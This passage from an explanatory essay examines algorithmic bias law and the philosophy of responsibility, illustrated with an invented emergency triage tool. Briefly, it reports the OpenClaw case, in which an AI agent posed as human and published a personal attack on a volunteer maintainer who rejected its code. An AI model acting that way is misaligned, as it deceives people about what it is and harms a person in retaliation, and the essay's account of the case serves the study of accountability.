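| Connecticut privacy law, as amended in 2025 | Let people opt out of some automated decisions and question the results | Very little of the four sectors |
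| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Publish an independent bias audit every year, and notify applicants | Hiring |
| EU AI Act, in stages from 2025 | Check data for bias, document high-risk systems and provide human oversight | Hiring, admissions, criminal justice and some health uses |

Under the Texas law, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent. A hospital there could use the cost algorithm without breaking this law if it did not intend to disadvantage Black patients. Texas employment law allows disparate impact claims, so a rejected job applicant has more protection than a patient.

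Illinois law comes closest to explicitly banning the postcode model. It prohibits employers from using zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic, and from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. California's civil rights regulations apply existing employment law to automated systems, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias. This gives employers a reason to do so, although they may try to keep the results secret, as the Workday case showed.

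Connecticut's Senate passed broad bills on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and 2025, but neither became law. The state's privacy law gives people some rights over automated decisions, but it exempts public bodies, universities and most data about job applicants.

European law reaches further. EU equality law forbids indirect racial discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, in employment, education and health care. The AI Act adds duties for those who develop or deploy AI systems. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban generally does not cover programs like PredPol, which predict where crimes will happen.

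The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring and admissions until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

A rule may achieve little if nobody enforces it, as New York City's experience shows. Employers there must publish the selection rates or scores of different groups, but they don't have to pass the four-fifths rule or any other test. They also decide whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. In 2024 a team led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Outsiders could not tell whether the others were breaking the law or had concluded that it did not cover them.

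The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received only two complaints in the first two years of enforcement, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

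## Who is morally responsible when nobody meant the harm

A law that requires intent may leave people harmed by a biased program without a legal claim. They can still ask who was to blame, who owed them an explanation and who should put things right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate someone, and so overlook the other senses of responsibility.

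*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes its account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. On this account, people are to blame for a harm if their faulty conduct caused it, whether the fault was intentional, reckless or negligent. A driver who accidentally hits a cyclist while reading a text message is still to blame.

The duty to answer for a mistake can extend beyond the person who made it. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes this duty as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the press. The actor must explain and justify what happened, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose consequences. For example, a hospital's chief executive may have to answer for a mistake that someone else made.

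Someone can have a duty to repair a harm without being at fault for it. The American transplant network restored the waiting time that Black patients had lost because of the kidney formula, without first deciding that anyone was to blame. A lack of intent is therefore only a partial defence against blame, and an even weaker reason for refusing to explain or repair a harm.

According to *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, Thomas Scanlon and Annabelle Lever, hold that discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's hostility or preference towards a group. If they are right, most bias in software is not wrongful discrimination. Using biased software could still be wrong for another reason, such as carelessness, so the three duties still largely apply.

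### An invented triage tool

Suppose an emergency department uses a program to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The program's developer bought records of past emergency visits from a data supplier. The developer trained the program to predict whether doctors would admit a patient to hospital, and treated admission as a sign of serious illness. The hospital bought the program and chose the cut-off score above which patients see a doctor at once. A triage nurse sees each score and can override it.

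Many hospitals in the records had few interpreters, so their doctors learned less about patients who spoke little English and sent home more of those who were seriously ill. The program therefore gives lower scores to patients who speak little English. The table shows what happens to the seriously ill patients who arrive over six months.

| Who sets priorities | English speakers who see a doctor at once | Patients needing an interpreter who see a doctor at once |
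|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 2,250 of 3,000 (75%) | 195 of 300 (65%) |
| Nurses with the program | 2,400 of 3,000 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |

With the program, 150 more English speakers see a doctor quickly, but 15 fewer patients who need an interpreter do. The gap between the two groups doubles from 10 percentage points to 20, although nobody wanted it to.

| | What they could know | What they could change | What they gained |
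|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which hospitals had few interpreters | What it told buyers about the records | A fee |
| Developer | Whether patients with low scores later turned out to be seriously ill | The label and the tests before sale | Income from sales |
| Hospital | How its own patients fared | The cut-off, the number of interpreters, and whether to use the program | Faster care for most patients |
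| Nurse | The condition of the patient in front of them | One patient's priority at a time | A little time |

At first, the developer is probably most to blame. It chose the label and could have tested it, and the 2019 study of the hospital cost algorithm had already shown that records of care can understate illness. The hospital was also careless if it never compared results for different groups of patients. The supplier did much of what it could if it told the developer about the shortage of interpreters. The nurse is least to blame, because someone who sees one patient at a time can hardly notice a difference between 60% and 80%.

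### When many people contribute

Helen Nissenbaum, who also helped classify bias in computer systems, warned in a 1996 article that computers were making it easier for people to avoid answering for harm. One reason was the problem of *many hands*. When many people contribute to a system, the person whose action most visibly led to the harm may not have made the important decision. In the example, the nurse sends the patient to the waiting room, but the developer chose the label.

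She identified three other barriers: people dismiss errors as inevitable bugs, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since updated these three barriers for machine learning.

When many people contribute to a harm, their responsibility can be harder to see without being any smaller. The developer could have prevented the harm by choosing a better label, and the hospital could have caught it by checking its own records. Each was careless regardless of what the other did, so blaming one does not require blaming the other less.

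Machine learning involves even more people, because developers often build on models that other companies have trained. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing the resulting harms an "addressable technical challenge". For the triage tool, contracts and emails would probably show who chose the label and who set the cut-off.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *No One to Blame*, they argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries within them. Drawing on 15 earlier publications and interviews with 27 AI professionals, they list 20 conditions that can have this effect. They found 17 of them in the case of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. A volunteer who maintained a software library rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, which then published a personal attack on the volunteer. The agent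 had presented itself as human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it.

This is good evidence that an agent's operator can be hard to find, but the agent did have one. Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability can become possible if, for instance, platforms require operators to identify themselves. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes finding ways to hold such an agent accountable, or an entity linked to it, such as its owner. This is unnecessary for the triage tool, because all four parties are easy to identify.

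One of the 20 conditions, which Nguyen and colleagues call *nominal responsibility*, does fit the hospital. It applies when someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. Suppose the hospital's policy gives the nurse the final decision, but managers allow one minute per patient and question every override. The nurse is then responsible mainly on paper, and the managers should answer for the nurse's decisions.

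### When the machine learns

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for what a machine does. He reasoned that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible when it works as the manual says, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could predict.

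In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody told the lift to do it. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, so it would have to find another way of dealing with the harm they cause. He noted that society already spreads the cost of some accidents that are nobody's fault through taxes and insurance.

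Critics reply that even if nobody controls each output, people still choose the system's label, threshold and use. In another of Matthias's examples, which supports the critics, the designers of a lung cancer diagnosis program made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thought they were right, but they had still decided which patients would bear the program's errors. The hospital makes a similar decision when it sets the cut-off for the triage tool.

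Matthias also conceded that the behaviour of learning machines can be statistically predictable. He did not think this helped, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not rule out a failure in any one of them. For inequality, however, a statistical prediction is often enough. The triage developer cannot know which patient the program will misjudge, but it can find out that the program misses 40% of seriously ill patients who need an interpreter and 20% of those who speak English. Matthias's argument is therefore much stronger for a freak accident than for a stable gap between groups.

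It would be somewhat stronger if the program kept learning at the hospital, since the gap could then change after the developer's tests. But the hospital could keep measuring the gap.

### The comparison with implicit bias

People can also be biased without meaning to be. Gabbrielle Johnson (2020) argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that bias in people and in programs can emerge from ways of processing information that seem harmless. This makes such bias hard to notice and hard to evaluate with the usual tools of ethics. A nurse who has worked without interpreters might come to assume that patients who say little are not very ill. The program could learn much the same pattern from the records, and nobody would have to dislike these patients in either case.

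The comparison explains how well-meaning developers can build a biased program, but it only partly excuses them, because a developer can run the program on thousands of past cases and count its mistakes, a check the nurse cannot easily make on their own assumptions. According to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Review of “Algorithmic bias”*, Johnson also argues that developers make value judgments when they choose a program's goal and decide what counts as success or as a mistake. The triage developer judged that admission to hospital was a close enough substitute for serious illness.

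### Duties for everyone who takes part

The shortage of interpreters began before anyone built the triage tool, and replacing the developer would not end it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) developed a theory for problems like this in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, with clothing made in sweatshops as her main example. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, so shoppers and executives were many steps away from the workers who suffered.

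On the usual approach, which Young called the *liability model*, people are responsible for a particular harm if they caused it, unless they acted involuntarily or were "excusably ignorant". Under her *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a duty to help change it, even if they did nothing blameworthy. The duty concerns the future more than the past. People can fulfil it only by acting together, because one shopper who stops buying a brand will not change conditions in its factories.

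In the triage example, the supplier, developer, hospital and nurse would all share this duty, as would the insurers and governments that decide whether to pay for interpreters. Patients could share it too, since Young thought that victims of injustice often know most about it and have the strongest interest in ending it. But those with more power to change the structure have a greater responsibility. The hospital can hire interpreters or press insurers to fund them, while the nurse can do little more than speak up.

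The model suits algorithmic inequality because, as *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) observes, a chain of causes can produce injustice without anyone being blameworthy at any point in it. Its weakness is that each person can easily neglect a duty that everyone shares. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the model leads us to downplay culpability, such as that of American voters for continuing the Iraq war. A developer could similarly describe its bad label as society's problem.

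Young's partial answer was that her model should supplement blame rather than replace it. She thought factory managers who had workers beaten were guilty of crimes, but that their guilt did not absolve the companies they supplied. By the same reasoning, the developer should answer for the label, and everyone else should still work on the shortage of interpreters. Young admitted that nobody can work to reform every unjust structure they take part in, and in her essay she did not settle how much each person must do.

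### Acting on the effects of past injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, asks how to treat the victim of a wrong someone else committed. In one example, a life insurer charges Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse and so more likely to die. The insurer did not abuse her, and its prediction may be accurate. But it uses the abuse as a reason to make her worse off, and so *compounds* the injustice. An employer can do the same by rejecting an applicant whose unfairly funded school left them with poor skills.

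Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a significant moral reason against an action, one that other reasons can outweigh. People do not need to be certain that past injustice caused a disadvantage, because they should act on the best evidence they have.

In the triage example, past injustice made the records inaccurate, and a better label would solve much of the problem. Hellman is more interested in cases where the data are accurate. Suppose the hospital has one intensive-care bed left, and a perfectly accurate program estimates each patient's chance of surviving with it. Rosa's chance is 50%, because for years her doctors failed to provide an interpreter and her diabetes got worse. Paul's is 60%. Giving the bed to Paul would compound the injustice to Rosa, but it might still be right because he is more likely to live.

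Now suppose the choice is between Rosa and Martin, whose chance is also 50%, but because of an inherited disease. They are equally badly off. Hellman's principle favours Rosa, although Hellman leaves open whether we should also avoid compounding misfortune.

Eidelson would presumably say that the hospital owes Rosa and Martin the same. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), he imagines a state that refuses a prisoner early release because a personality test predicts violence. Childhood abuse affected the result, but the state cares about the risk of violence, whatever caused it. In Eidelson's view, the state therefore owes the prisoner only what it owes anyone else who is as badly off, as dangerous and as responsible for their situation.

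He objects to accurate predictions for a different reason. If they repeatedly direct opportunities away from one racial group, they strengthen stereotypes and concentrate disadvantage in families and neighbourhoods. That harms people the program never scored. On this view, the hospital should worry less about why Rosa is ill than about whether its beds regularly go to the same groups.

Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* summarises a third view, held by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. He thinks the real duty is to avoid causing more harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. This duty would count in Rosa's favour even if her illness were inherited and she had suffered an unrelated injustice, such as an employer stealing her wages.

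Hellman has replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. His account seems to better explain why a disparity matters when nobody can trace each person's disadvantage to a past wrong, as is usual with large data sets. Hers better explains why Amy has a personal complaint against the insurer.

### After someone reports the harm

Suppose researchers publish the triage gap after six months, and the hospital keeps using the program unchanged for another six. If the same number of patients arrive, another 15 who need an interpreter will wait, although nurses working without the program would have sent them straight to a doctor. The hospital still does not want these delays, but it can no longer say that it did not know about them.

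It could also easily remedy the problem by telling nurses to ignore the score for patients who need an interpreter and to keep using the program for everyone else. If the nurses then did as well as before, 195 of these patients would see a doctor at once, as would 2,400 English speakers. Continuing without this change looks reckless, whereas the original failure to check was only negligent.

The report changes the other parties' duties too. The developer should warn every hospital that uses the program and start work on a better label. If it warns nobody, it may be more to blame than a hospital that does not know about the problem. The supplier should tell other buyers about the records. The nurse has a reason to distrust low scores for certain patients, and should tell managers if the policy makes overrides difficult. At St George's, the junior administrator complained, and responsibility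 then shifted to the people who could have acted on the complaint.

A published report can be wrong, so the hospital may reasonably take time to check it, but it should explain what it is checking and protect patients in the meantime. Cooper and colleagues point out that as tools for finding errors improve, a mistake that once seemed inevitable can become evidence of negligence.

The hospital should also try to repair the past harm. The program missed 120 of the 300 patients and nurses alone would have missed 105, but the hospital can't identify which 15 waited because of the program. It could, however, review the records of all 120 and offer follow-up care to anyone who needs it.

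### Could blame make things worse?

Holding people responsible for every disparity could discourage them from using software that helps. Suppose the developer improves the triage tool, so that 80% of seriously ill English speakers and 72% of those who need an interpreter see a doctor at once. Both groups do better than when nurses decide alone, and the gap between them falls from 10 points to 8. If critics blame the hospital for any gap that remains with the tool but ignore the larger gap without it, the hospital has a reason to reject the tool. If it does, 21 patients who need an interpreter would wait unnecessarily over six months.

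This is a strong argument against blaming people for a gap without considering the alternatives, but a much weaker one against making them measure and explain it. A hospital that rejects the improved program should have to explain that decision too. But if lawyers can use the results to sue, the duty to explain may discourage testing or lead companies to keep their tests secret, as Workday did.

An unequal outcome is also not necessarily wrong. If patients who need an interpreter more often come to the emergency department with minor problems, perhaps because they have no regular doctor, a good triage program should give priority to a smaller share of them. The original tool was worse because it delayed people who were just as ill as those it put first. Eidelson argues that in an unequal society, even fair and accurate predictions will usually differ between groups. Such a difference may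 give us a reason to change who gets opportunities, but it does not prove that the developer did anything wrong.

Acting responsibly can also put a company at a disadvantage. Hellman notes that if only one insurer stops charging abuse victims more and spreads the cost among its other customers, some of those customers will leave for cheaper rivals. She suggests that a law binding all insurers may be necessary. The triage developer has the same problem if it pays for careful tests and its competitors do not. Hospitals could help by refusing to buy any program that hasn't been carefully tested.
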